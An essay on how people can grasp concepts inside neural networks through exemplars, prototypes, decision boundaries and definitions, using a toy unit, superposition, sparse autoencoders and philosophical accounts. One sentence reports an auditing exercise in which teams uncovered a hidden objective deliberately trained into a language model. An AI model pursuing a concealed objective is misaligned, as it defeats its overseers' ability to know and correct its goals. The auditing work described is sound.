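# Understanding machine concepts through examples, typical cases, boundary cases and definitions

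## Concepts, and four ways to grasp one

A concept lets a person or a system treat different things as the same kind of thing. Someone who has the concept of a dog can see a chihuahua and a wolfhound for the first time and treat both as dogs. Machine-learning systems, which are computer programs that learn a task from data, also come to group different things together, and no one designed many of these groupings. Some resemble ordinary human concepts, while others match nothing that people have a name for.

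People grasp an ordinary concept in four ways. They know some of its instances, what a typical instance is like, and where the concept stops applying, and sometimes they can define it. The question is whether the same four ways can give people a real understanding of a concept that formed inside a machine, and what each adds to the others.

### What a concept is

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main answers. Most cognitive scientists take a concept to be a mental representation, so the concept of a cat is something in the head that stands for cats and occurs in thoughts about them. Some philosophers hold that the concept of a cat is an ability, such as being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain conclusions about them. Others say concepts are abstract objects, roughly the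 meanings of words, which would exist even if no one ever thought them. The definition in the opening sentence above is neutral among these answers, and the four ways of grasping a concept mostly don't depend on which one is right.

Concepts are easy to confuse with words. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho point out in *Concepts and Categorization* that "dog", the French "chien" and a picture of a dog can all bring up the same concept. One word can also mean more than one thing: a "school" may be a building that burned down or an institution with strict discipline. And people seem to have some concepts they have no word for, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. That possibility matters for machines because their internal groupings come without labels.

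A concept also differs from its extension, the set of all the things the concept applies to, which psychologists usually call a category. The extension of "dog" contains every dog. People have the concept after meeting a few dozen dogs, so having it can't require having the whole extension in mind. Someone can also have two concepts with the same extension without knowing it. Babylonian astronomers, for example, had two concepts of Venus and did not realise that both referred to the same planet.

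The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also distinguishes a concept from the information a person keeps about the things it covers, such as that Rex next door bites or that dogs mostly have four legs. This information may be incomplete or wrong. Someone who believes that arthritis affects muscles is still thinking about arthritis, but the belief is false. It helps to think of exemplars, prototypes, boundaries and definitions as four kinds of such information. Each gives a person a partial grasp of a concept, but someone can know one of them well and still be mistaken about what the concept covers.

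### What people use concepts for

Sorting is the most obvious use of concepts, though it is rarely the goal. Goldstone and colleagues cite an estimate that people can tell at least 10,000 colours apart, but people get by with far fewer colour concepts. Rips, Smith and Medin (2012), in *Concepts and Categories*, use the example of a flashlight. Once you recognise a cylindrical object as a flashlight, you can infer, before seeing any of this, that it has batteries and a switch, and that pressing the switch will normally produce a beam of light. If the object also turns out to have an emergency siren, you can add sirens to what you know about flashlights, and perhaps wonder whether phones have them too.

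Concepts can also be combined to understand new phrases. Few people have come across the phrase "trout flashlight", but most could work out that it might mean a flashlight for catching trout or one with a trout printed on it. Concepts let people communicate too, provided that their concepts match well enough. If one person's concept of a cell phone corresponds to another person's concept of a flashlight, they will misunderstand each other when one asks to make a call.

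These uses affect one another, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the rest. *Concepts Do More Than Categorize* (Solomon, Medin and Lynch, 1999) describes an experiment in which people diagnosed invented diseases from lists of symptoms and then chose a treatment. Only some of the symptoms determined the right treatment. When people later went back to diagnosing, they did better with those symptoms, so using the concept to choose treatments had changed how they sorted. The paper also reports a study in which landscapers sorted trees by their role in a garden (shade trees, ornamental trees, weed trees) but used botanical groups to make biological inferences from one kind of tree to another.

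The most common way to check whether someone understands a machine's concept is to ask them to predict how the machine will classify new cases. This tests sorting, and a person could pass it and still be unable to do much else with the concept.

### Four ways to grasp one concept

The concept of a bachelor is the stock example in philosophy, mostly because it seems so easy to define, but a person can also grasp it in other ways.

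**Exemplars.** You might know some bachelors, such as an uncle who never married and the man in the flat upstairs. Each is an exemplar, a particular instance of the concept that you remember or that somebody shows you. When you meet a new man, you decide if he is a bachelor by asking whether he resembles these men more than he resembles the husbands you know. Exemplar theory, which Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978 and Nosofsky developed in the 1980s, holds that a concept in the mind consists only of remembered cases, which people compare with new things.

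**Prototype.** You might instead picture the typical bachelor, who is perhaps thirty, lives alone and eats out a lot. A prototype summarizes what is typical of a concept's instances. It can be an average, which may not match any actual bachelor, or the single most representative bachelor; *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024) allows for both. Prototype theory comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose work in the 1970s built on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark about family resemblance. Members of a family tend to look alike even when no single feature, such as the nose, is common to all of them. Similarly, the theory holds that a thing falls under a concept when it has enough of the typical features, no matter which ones.

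**Decision boundary.** Or you might know where the concept stops applying. A boy of five is unmarried and male, but hardly anyone would call him a bachelor. The pope is a harder case, and so is a man who has lived with the same partner for twenty years without marrying her. Imagine that the boy grows older and nothing else about him changes. At some age he starts to count as a bachelor, and that age is one point on the decision boundary, the set of points at which a classification changes. The idea that the mind represents a concept by its boundary comes mainly from the psychologist Ashby and his colleagues, who have worked on it since the 1980s.

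**Definition.** Finally, you might be able to define a bachelor as an unmarried man. A definition states conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A bachelor must be unmarried and must be a man, and anyone who meets both conditions is a bachelor, including the pope. The view that concepts have this structure is called the classical theory, and the search for such definitions goes back to ancient philosophy. In psychology, its best-known form comes from Bruner, Goodnow and Austin, who in 1956 had people discover the rule behind a set of flash cards by picking cards and hearing whether each one fitted.

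A diagram in Goldstone and colleagues' chapter compares three of the four ways to grasp a concept. It shows 19 objects as circles on a plane, in four clusters. In exemplar theory, the mind stores the circles. In prototype theory, it stores four triangles, one at the middle of each cluster. In boundary theory, it stores the lines that separate the clusters. The fourth way, a definition, would be a sentence accompanying the diagram, such as "everything longer than three centimetres, whatever its colour".

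Psychologists proposed these as rival accounts of what people have in their heads. Because the evidence on each is mixed, Goldstone and colleagues conclude that people use several strategies and switch between them. The rivalry matters less for understanding machines. We can treat the four as modes of understanding, or ways a person may grasp a concept, and ask how well each would work on its own.

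### The machine's side

A classifier assigns each input to one of several kinds. For example, it might label a photograph "dog" or "cat". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which compute their answers in many small steps of arithmetic. At each step, the network multiplies some incoming numbers by adjustable weights and adds up the results.

Training sets the network's weights. A program gives the network an example with a known answer, measures how far the output is from that answer, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with one example after another for a very long time. Nobody writes down a rule for recognising dogs. If the finished network recognises dogs well, the rule it follows is somewhere in the weights, and no one has put it into words.

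A unit, also called a neuron, is one place in the network where such a sum turns into a single number. Every input gives every unit a value, and a unit "fires" when its value rises above some threshold, often zero. Occasionally a unit's value tracks something recognisable. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose value matched reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative. They warn against taking the name literally, because what the unit tracks probably differs systematically from what people mean by sentiment, in ways that nobody has worked out.

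That warning is a good reason to use a term that does not assume any match with human ideas. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value for any input is determined by some function of the machine. By this definition, "the machine refuses to answer" and "neuron 1383 fires" are both machine concepts. The definition is broad, and some philosophers would object to the word "concept". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) discusses the view of Boge, who holds that networks have only stand-ins for concepts.

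A network's representation space is the space in which it places each input as a point. If a stage of the network has 500 units, an input produces 500 values, which are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. Distance works there much as it does on a sheet of paper, and inputs that produce similar values land close together. Psychologists build a similar space by collecting people's judgements of how alike various objects are, then computing a position for each object so that the distances fit the judgements. The diagram with the 19 circles therefore carries over readily to machines. An exemplar is a point in the space, an average prototype is the centre of a cloud of points, and a decision boundary is a surface that cuts through the space.

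A feature direction is a direction in representation space along which some property of the input varies. The further a point lies in that direction, the more of the property its input has. The reading for an input is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by a fixed number. For example, if two units have values 3 and 4 and the direction's numbers are 0.6 and 0.8, the reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A single unit is the simplest case of a direction, with the number 1 for that unit and 0 for all the rest. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches that individual neurons are poor targets for interpretation, and researchers now often study directions instead. This makes little difference to the four modes, because a direction with a threshold on its reading sorts inputs into two groups just as a firing unit does.

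### Unit U

A made-up machine concept will make the four modes easier to compare. Imagine a network whose inputs are bars of light on a dark screen. Each bar has a length x and a brightness y. Both run from 0 to 10, and every combination is equally likely, so the inputs are spread evenly over a 10-by-10 square.

The network contains a unit, U, that fires when x + y exceeds 10, except when x and y both exceed 9. Its value is x + y when it fires and 0 otherwise.

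A bar with length 7 and brightness 6 makes U fire at strength 13. A bar with length 3 and brightness 4 does not make U fire, because the sum, 7, is less than 10. A bar with length 9.5 and brightness 9.5 has a sum of 19, but U does not fire because the bar falls under the exception. The exception covers a 1 by 1 corner of the square, which is 1% of all inputs. The machine concept here is "U fires", and its extension is the set of bars that make U fire, which is 49% of all bars.

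The odd corner is there because nothing in training forces a unit to follow a tidy rule. U is much simpler than anything in a real network. Its inputs vary in just two respects, both of which have names, while a photograph consists of many thousands of numbers. We also know U's whole rule from the start, which is almost never true of a real unit, so we can check exactly where a person who has only one of the modes would go wrong.

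Goldstone and colleagues observe, somewhat cynically, that psychologists tend to find evidence for whichever theory suits the concepts they picked for the experiment. Concepts built from simple rules produce evidence that people use rules, and concepts with odd exceptions produce evidence that people memorise individual cases. U is a simple rule with an odd exception, so it isn't neutral either, and a success or failure on U is better evidence about concepts with that structure than about others.

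We will apply each of the four modes to U in the same way. A person who does not know the rule receives only exemplars, only a prototype, only information about the boundary, or only a definition, and then predicts whether U will fire for a bar they have never seen.

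## What counts as a concept inside a machine

Kim and colleagues count a property as a machine concept if some function of the machine determines its value for every input, so almost anything qualifies. This broad definition suits their purpose because they test how well a person understands a property by asking for predictions on new inputs, which works for any property. Three awkward cases show how broad the definition is.

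A bar with length 7.004 and brightness 6.003 gives U a value of 13.007, so it has the property "the third decimal of U's value is a 7". The definition applies to this property because the machine determines whether each bar has it. But the network does not treat the bars that have it as one kind of thing, and no later step uses the third decimal. Other functions, such as "the twelfth weight is positive", do not sort the inputs at all because they have the same value for every input.

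Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, recalls a nineteenth-century complaint about the theory that people form concepts by ignoring differences. If ignoring differences is enough, then cherries and raw meat give us the concept "red juicy food", which seems arbitrary. The usual answer is to restrict which groupings count. In one mathematical version, formal concept analysis, a set of things counts as a concept only if some of the properties on a list pick out exactly that set. This keeps out random collections, but somebody has to write the list first, and nobody has the right list for a network in advance. Otsuka notes that writing a list takes ingenuity and knowledge of the field.

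The next case is a property that people can work out from the network's units but that the network never uses. Suppose an earlier stage has one unit for a bar's length and another for its brightness. Subtracting one value from the other shows which is larger, but U doesn't depend on the result, and perhaps nothing else in the network does either.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal values. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained to tell whether a statement given to a language model was true. Azaria and Mitchell wrote of extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes often relied on features that went along with truth only in the training statements, and that a state has to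 drive behaviour to count as a belief. Marks and Tegmark later shifted models' internal values along directions that their own probes had found, which made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is much better evidence because it shows that the models use the information.

An output class, such as an image classifier's "gibbon", is plainly a machine concept, but people chose its label and training pictures. Kim and colleagues admit that human and machine concepts can't be cleanly separated. For example, when a language model scores answers for quality, its notion of "good" is partly human, because people trained and prompted it. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) looks instead at groupings that form in the middle of a network and help it recognise several output classes, because these suggest that the network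 has learned how concepts relate to one another. An output class can still cover different things from the human concept with the same name. In a well-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues added noise, too faint for people to notice, to a photograph of a panda. A classifier labelled the result a gibbon, so its "gibbon" class includes that picture.

### Stricter candidates

People who want a narrower definition usually start by requiring a concept to have a particular location in the network. The simplest version requires a single unit with a threshold, and U meets that requirement.

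A feature direction is less demanding, because the property may be spread over many units as long as a weighted sum picks it out. For example, the earlier stage has one unit for length and one for brightness. If the two values are added with equal weight, a threshold of 10 on the total gives the same answer as U on 99% of bars. It fails in the odd corner of the square, and no other direction in that space would fix this, because a threshold on a direction always cuts the square along a straight line.

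Researchers can find a direction for a human concept using TCAV, a method that Been Kim and others published in 2018. They collect pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't, run both sets through the network, and record the internal values. A simple classifier then finds the direction that best separates the two sets. Finally, the researchers check whether moving a picture's values along that direction changes the output. Using TCAV, they found that one network relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines and that another associated aprons with women.

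This candidate fits U exactly, because a region of representation space can have any shape and U's region is a triangle with a small square missing. But it also lets back in the third-decimal property, whose region is about 900 thin stripes. We could rule out the stripes by requiring that everything between two members is also a member, but that would rule out U too. U fires for a bar with length 9.9 and brightness 8.9 and for a bar with length 8.9 and brightness 9.9, but not for the bar halfway between them, which falls in the missing square.

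Units, directions and regions describe where a concept is in a network. To find out what the concept does, we can run a causal test, in which we change the internal values and see whether the behaviour changes. Bau and colleagues did this in 2018 with an image-generating network. They found units that were active where the network drew trees, and set those units to zero. The more of them they switched off, the fewer trees appeared. What we have said so far about U doesn't show whether it would pass such a test. If every later weight on U is zero, U can fire often without affecting anything.

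Williams and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the one right way to divide up a network. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these is the true level. They would judge a division by what it helps people explain, predict or change. They also warn that "feature" sometimes means the thing inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes what it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The wide definition is the useful one for the four modes, because a person can try to grasp any of these properties. Showing that the network uses the property requires separate evidence.

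### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Many units in a network respond to more than one kind of thing, so people can't give every unit a single label. Researchers call these units polysemantic. Olah and colleagues had a program construct images that made one such unit respond as strongly as possible. Across three runs with slightly different settings, the images contained what look like cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies.

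The main explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can fit more features than it has units by giving them directions that overlap a little. For example, a network with two units can distinguish cats, cars and bees by using three directions 120 degrees apart. A cat then produces the values (0.87, 0.5), a car (−0.87, 0.5) and a bee (0, −1). The second unit has the value 0.5 for both cats and cars, so it looks polysemantic when examined alone.

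We can still tell them apart by direction. The reading along the cat direction is about 1 for a cat (0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5) and about −0.5 for a car or a bee. If a picture has both a cat and a car, the values add up to (0, 1), and the cat and car readings fall to 0.5, which is still positive. If all three are present, the values cancel to (0, 0) and every reading is 0. So the scheme works as long as few features are present at once. Here two units represent only three features, but a space of 500 dimensions has room for far more than 500 directions that are nearly at right angles.

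It's less clear why networks would need to save space. Räz points out that many successful networks have more adjustable weights than their training examples seem to require. Randomness in the training process might explain some of the compression instead.

If superposition is right, people should look for the directions rather than study single units. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for this. It is a simple second network that researchers train on recordings of the first network's activity. Its first half turns, say, 500 unit values into 10,000 feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its second half has one direction for each feature, and rebuilds the original 500 values by multiplying each direction by its feature's strength and adding the results. Training reduces the sum of the error in the rebuilt values and a penalty on large feature strengths. The penalty keeps most features at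 zero.

In the example with two units, a perfect sparse autoencoder would turn (0.87, 0.5) into "feature one 1, feature two 0, feature three 0". A person would still have to work out that feature one represents cats. The penalty can also distort the result. To describe a picture with a cat and a car, (0, 1), the autoencoder needs two features at strength 1. If cats and cars often appear together, an autoencoder with room for a fourth feature can halve the penalty by using one feature for the pair. The resulting features therefore depend partly on how many the researchers allowed and how large they made the penalty.

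Sparse autoencoders had a mixed reputation in 2025. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team gave the method lower priority. The same month, researchers at Anthropic described an exercise in which three of four teams, with sparse autoencoders among their tools, discovered a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a language model. DeepMind still released a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models in December. Going into 2026, the method looked more useful for suggesting what a network might represent than for establishing it.

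### Freiesleben's case against single units

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben critiques the popular view that neural networks work well, that they do so by learning human concepts, and that they store each concept in a single unit. He accepts the first claim because of the networks' practical success, though the theory behind it is shaky.

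On the second part, he thinks the evidence is mixed. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only patterns peculiar to its first dataset. The TCAV results also suggest that some of what networks learn matches human concepts. But a network that had learned all and only human concepts would not mistake the noisy panda for a gibbon. Work by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that such mistakes often come from features that people don't use but that predict the right answer on new pictures. The fine texture of a sweater might be one such feature. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and he suspects that useful non-human concepts outnumber useful human ones.

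His argument against the third part begins with two requirements. For part of a network to represent a concept, it has to be active when instances of the concept are present, and removing or altering it has to take away or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. He then argues that single units do badly on both.

Much of the evidence on the first requirement comes from network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. They compared the part of a picture where a unit was most active with the part people had marked as, say, an airplane. The score is the area the two share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The best examples scored about 30%, and Bau and colleagues counted any score above 4% as a match. A score of 30% is better than it sounds, because two patches of 100 pixels must share 46 pixels to get it (46/154 is about 0.3). They need to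 share only 8 pixels to reach 4%. Even in the network that did best, few units reached 4% for any concept, and as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

On the second requirement, a follow-up study found that removing units reduced performance on the relevant class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben adds that networks don't seem to need units that specialise. During training, Leavitt and Morcos discouraged units from responding selectively to one class, and this sometimes improved performance.

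Olah and colleagues hold instead that units store separate concepts, and that a network combines these in something like logical steps. Freiesleben replies that the images Olah's team constructs change with the settings, and that people are prone to see familiar things in them.

A better reply about removal is that if 37 units respond to airplanes, taking out one leaves 36, so a small loss doesn't show that the missing unit had no role. Freiesleben guesses that removing all 37 would also make little difference, but he cites no experiment. The disappearing trees are some evidence against this guess, although they come from a network that generates images. His case against single units seems strong to me only as the claim that one unit is rarely the whole of a concept. Networks may still store concepts across many units, which he lists as an alternative and which superposition would predict.

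### Räz on naming what a network has learned

Räz asks how researchers who find a unit or direction that responds to airplanes know that "airplane" is the right name for it. A concept has an extension and a meaning, which for him includes the inferences it supports, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Existing methods identify a concept through a limited set of instances that people supply or inspect. Any such set fits more than one meaning, so the name depends on a human interpretation that the instances don't fully justify.

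His example is a network that Bau and colleagues trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. It seemed to have learned "airplane" without anyone giving it that label. But the network might be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars rather than to an airplane. If every airplane in the dataset is also a shiny tube with bars, we can't tell from the pictures which one it is responding to.

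Choosing names from a fixed list makes this worse, because the right name may not be on the list. Suppose the only names available for U are "long", for bars with length above 5, and "bright", for bars with brightness above 5. Half of all bars are long, U fires for 49%, and 36.5% are both long and make U fire. Network dissection's score, applied to sets of bars, divides that 36.5% by the 62.5% that are long or make U fire, which gives 58%. That is nearly twice the best score in the airplane study's family of results, so U would be named "long bar", even though "bright bar" would score the same.

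Räz suggests using several methods together. If TCAV and constructed images both point to airplanes, that is better evidence than either alone, since they work in different ways. But they share a weakness, because both rely on people to decide what a set of pictures has in common. He also suggests building artificial datasets with labeled intermediate parts, such as paws and fur, so that researchers can check whether a method finds those parts.

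None of this shows that networks lack concepts. Räz takes the problem from the philosopher Quine, who raised it about interpreting what other people say. Räz thinks networks learn something about meaning as well as extension, because they learn features, such as fur, that several classes share. A name for a unit is therefore a hypothesis, and people should test it on cases that fit one name but not its rivals.

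### Boge on proxies

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, doubts that networks learn concepts at all, though on the account he uses even animals can have them. A dog might treat a second dog as a hunting partner on some days and a threat on others, and a third dog always as a threat. It can therefore apply different concepts to the same individual and the same concept to different individuals. Concepts on this account are also fairly stable, open to revision, and connected to other meaningful concepts.

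His first premise is that networks contain things that function as concepts in some tasks. One piece of evidence is SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues trained to predict the position of a swinging pendulum. All the information had to pass through three units. After training, one unit tracked how springy the pendulum's motion was, another tracked how quickly it died down, and the third did almost nothing. Physicists use the same two quantities, but nobody had supplied them to the network.

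His second premise is that these things fail when the task changes, in ways that a real concept would not. The image generator with the tree units also had units that put greyish-violet smudges into its pictures. Someone who understands bedrooms would not learn that smudges belong with beds, and the researchers removed the smudges by switching off those units, without teaching the network anything. In other studies, a few randomly placed pixels made a classifier fail. Boge compares this to a police officer who fails to recognise a fugitive because of a little make-up. We would hardly explain the mistake by saying the officer has an alien concept of the fugitive.

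So he proposes that networks have functional concept proxies. A proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in some set, but not in at least one task outside it. The category is broad enough to include automatic doors, which he grants presumably have a proxy for "person", although their designers built it in. He finds neural networks special because they develop proxies in training.

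Zhou and Firestone reply that a network's mistakes may be less alien than they look, because in several experiments people could predict which wrong label a network would give to a doctored picture. The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot answer "panda, but something is off". Boge answers that the experiments cover only some of the doctored pictures, and that many others make no sense to people.

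A harder problem for Boge is that people's concepts also work for some tasks and fail for others. Freiesleben mentions a child who can add positive numbers but gets confused when one of them is negative, and says that the child has learned the concept of addition to a degree. The child's partial grasp also seems to fit the definition of a proxy. Boge could reply that the child can go on to connect addition with negative numbers, whereas a network trained on one fixed objective cannot enrich its proxies in that way. But then whether a network has concepts depends on how people train it. Boge allows that attributing concepts may become more defensible for systems that take in several kinds of input, such as text and images. Such systems are now common, and his evidence comes mostly from older image networks, so it doesn't settle whether the newer systems have concepts or only proxies.

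### The four modes without machine concepts in the full sense

Even if Boge is right, people can still ask for exemplars, a prototype, a boundary and a definition, because none of these requires the machine to understand anything. U has no links to other meaningful ideas and does not stand in for any human concept, but it still has exemplars (the bars that make it fire), a prototype (the average of those bars), a boundary (where it stops firing) and a definition (a rule that covers all those bars). A proxy has at least instances and a boundary, though some proxies may have no definition short enough for a person to use.

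People could no longer assume that what is true of the human concept is also true of the machine's. Someone who recognises a flashlight can infer that it has batteries. But a unit that responds to airplanes may have nothing to do with flying, and may not respond to a child's drawing of an airplane, so each such inference has to be checked separately.

A proxy also makes the choice of cases more important. By definition it behaves like the concept on some tasks, so a person who sees it only on those tasks cannot discover the difference. Someone who studied how the classifier applies the label "gibbon" to ordinary photographs would learn the human concept of a gibbon, and would then wrongly predict the label it gives the panda.

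## What it takes to understand a concept

A person may correctly predict the classifier's labels for a thousand ordinary photographs but get its label for the panda wrong. Whether they understand the classifier's "gibbon" class depends on what counts as understanding, and people use at least four different standards.

Someone can understand gold in some of these ways and not others. A jeweller may recognise gold on sight without being able to say how. A pupil who has memorised that gold is the element with atomic number 79 can state what makes something gold, but may not be able to pick a gold ring out of a tray of brass ones. An electrician can infer that a gold contact won't corrode, even if he has never heard of atomic numbers. A chemist knows that the things we call gold belong together because each of their atoms has 79 protons, which gives them their shared colour and weight.

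### Leibniz and Peirce on grades of knowledge

The philosopher Leibniz, in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684, translated 2004), arranged knowledge in grades. At the bottom is an obscure notion, which is too weak to let you recognise the thing again. His example is a flower he once saw and can't now tell from others like it. A clear notion is good enough for recognition, but it is still confused if you can't list the marks that set the thing apart. We know the colour red in this way, so we can't explain it to a blind man. Painters can often tell good work from bad, yet all they can say about the bad work is that it lacks a certain something. A notion is distinct when you can list the marks, as an assayer, whose job is to test metals, can for gold. (Jonathan Bennett's translation has "vivid" and "clear" where most English writers have "clear" and "distinct".)

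You may be able to list a concept's marks but only recognise the marks themselves, not define them. Someone may know that gold is heavy and yellow, for example, but have no list of marks for yellow. Leibniz calls such knowledge inadequate. He wasn't sure that people have any fully adequate knowledge, though he thought our knowledge of numbers comes close. Descriptions of machine concepts often have this weakness. "This unit responds to sad texts" is at best as clear as our grasp of "sad", and it is also inaccurate if the unit responds to different texts from the ones we would call sad.

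Leibniz also noticed that much of our thinking consists of handling words. When we think about a chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides, we mostly use the words "thousand", "equal" and "side" and trust that we could explain them. We can miss a contradiction when we think this way. "The fastest motion" seems to make sense, but if a wheel's rim moved at that speed, the end of a spoke extended past the rim would move faster. So Leibniz wanted definitions that show the thing defined is possible, and he thought the most useful ones explain how it can be produced.

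Nearly two centuries later, the American philosopher Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), complained that logic books still stopped at clear and distinct ideas. He kept familiarity as the first grade of clearness and definition as the second, but he thought little of either. He wrote that recognising a thing in every form it might take would need an extraordinary intellect, while recognising it without hesitation in ordinary cases gives only "a subjective feeling of mastery which may be entirely mistaken". Definitions, in his view, put our existing beliefs in order but teach us nothing new.

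To reach Peirce's third grade of understanding, we ask what practical effects the thing could conceivably have. He says our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the thing. Calling something hard, for example, means that many other substances will not scratch it. Peirce then imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. In 1878 he thought it would be odd but not false to call this diamond soft. He later came to think it would be false. That view suits machine concepts better, because a network's weights determine whether U would fire for a bar even if nobody ever shows it that bar.

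Exemplars and prototypes mostly give a person clear but confused knowledge, because they let someone judge a new bar by its likeness to other bars without being able to say what makes something a bar. Knowing the decision boundary improves recognition where likeness helps least, but people can also know a boundary without being able to put it into words. Kim and colleagues point out that native speakers produce fluent sentences but struggle to teach the rules they follow. A definition gives distinct knowledge, which is also adequate if the person fully understands every condition in the definition.

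The four modes account less well for inference and for knowing why. A prototype lets us guess what else is probably true of an instance, and a definition lets us deduce what must be true. If U fires for a bar of length 3, for example, the bar's brightness must be above 7. But none of the modes covers how U's firing affects the rest of the network, which is the kind of effect Peirce would ask about. They also don't explain why training produced such a unit, so we know U's whole rule but not why the corner is missing.

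### Different concepts for the same things

A standard philosophical example, which goes back to Quine, is the pair "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". If every creature with one also had the other, we could watch someone sort animals all day without finding out which concept she was using, even though hearts pump blood and kidneys filter it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Christopher Peacocke's test for telling such concepts apart. Two concepts are different if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. For example, "every creature with a heart has a heart" is uninformative, but it becomes informative when the second "a heart" is replaced with "kidneys". Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, make the same point with "gold" and "element with atomic number 79", which refer to the same stuff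 but characterise it differently.

Machine concepts can share an extension in the same way. Suppose a later unit, W, receives only U's value and fires when that value is above 5. U's value is above 10 whenever U fires and 0 otherwise, so W fires for exactly the same bars as U. Anyone who can predict when U fires can therefore predict when W fires, and vice versa.

If a machine concept is only a property with a value for every input, I think a person who gets every value right understands the whole concept, as long as the only goal is to predict the unit. But people often want to change a network as well, and sorting inputs correctly doesn't tell them what a change will do. For example, it wouldn't tell them that switching off U also switches off W, while switching off W leaves U unchanged.

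### Concepts that depend on theories

If a guest at a party jumps into the swimming pool fully dressed, we may well conclude that he is drunk. We call him drunk because that would explain what he did, even though few people would list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people and he may not resemble any drunk person we have met. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin used this example in 1985 to argue that similarity can't fully account for how people group things. On their view, concepts also depend on people's theories about how the world works, which can be loose sets of causal beliefs that they have never put into words.

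The best-known evidence comes from Frank Keil's 1989 experiments with transformed animals. In the version that the science video publisher JoVE demonstrates, doctors shave some of a raccoon's fur, dye the rest black, bleach a white stripe down its back and put a sack of "super smelly stuff" inside it. The child then says what the animal is now. Kindergarten children tended to say it had become a skunk, but fourth-graders said it was still a raccoon. When the doctors altered an artifact, children of all ages said it had turned into something else.

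Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, ran a similar experiment with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, and her results are less clear. She was concerned that Keil's interviewer knew what Keil expected to find and may have questioned children for longer about animals than about artifacts, so her own interviewer followed a fixed script and did not know the hypotheses. Asplin scored each answer from 1 (the thing has changed) to 3 (it is still what it was). For familiar animals and plants, first answers averaged 1.0 at age seven, 1.35 at ten and 1.6 among adults. The trend with age matches Keil's, but the adult score is low. If nearly all the adults' answers were 1s and 3s, only about 30% were 3s.

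The same adults averaged 2.27 when the interviewer asked about offspring, which by the same arithmetic means that over 60% of answers favoured the original kind. Some participants said that an animal had changed and still expected it to have babies of the old kind. They classified the animal by its looks but predicted its offspring from what they believed about inheritance. They reasoned in much the same way about animals they probably didn't know, such as the hoatzin, a tree-climbing bird that the doctors turned into a goose. So people seem to have a causal theory of animals, and they apply it to new kinds. But the theory doesn't always decide what they call an animal, contrary to what the strongest version of the theory view would predict.

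The theory view also has trouble accounting for mistakes. If a concept included the theory that goes with it, a person with a wrong theory of a disease might not have the concept of that disease.

### Partial understanding

In 1979, the philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, such as that it makes his wrists stiff and is more common in old people. He tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it in his thigh. The man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge argued that the man had a false belief about arthritis. If he had been using a private concept that also covered aching thighs, what he told the doctor would have been true and needed no correction.

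Hilary Putnam had made a related point a few years earlier, using himself as the example. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and he knew the same thing about both, that they are big trees that lose their leaves. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because other people can tell the trees apart and he relied on them to settle what the word covers.

These cases suggest that a person can think and talk about a kind of thing while knowing very little about it. The same is true of machine concepts, since anyone who has read the words "neuron 1383 fires" can wonder what makes it fire. But Putnam could have asked a botanist, whereas there are no experts on neuron 1383 to ask. The network determines which inputs the phrase covers, and people can run it on as many inputs as they like without finding out what the ones that make the neuron fire have in common. It therefore makes more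 sense to ask how much someone understands of a machine concept, and in what respects, than whether they have it.

### Understanding a concept without adopting it

People often understand concepts that they don't use themselves. Someone who doesn't keep kosher can learn which foods are kosher and work out what an observant friend will order. Historians of chemistry can explain what eighteenth-century chemists counted as phlogiston, although they don't believe it exists.

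A person can treat a machine's concept in the same way. Kim and colleagues imagine a language model that rates answers highly when they are flowery. Someone who discovers this can predict the model's ratings and still think those answers are bad.

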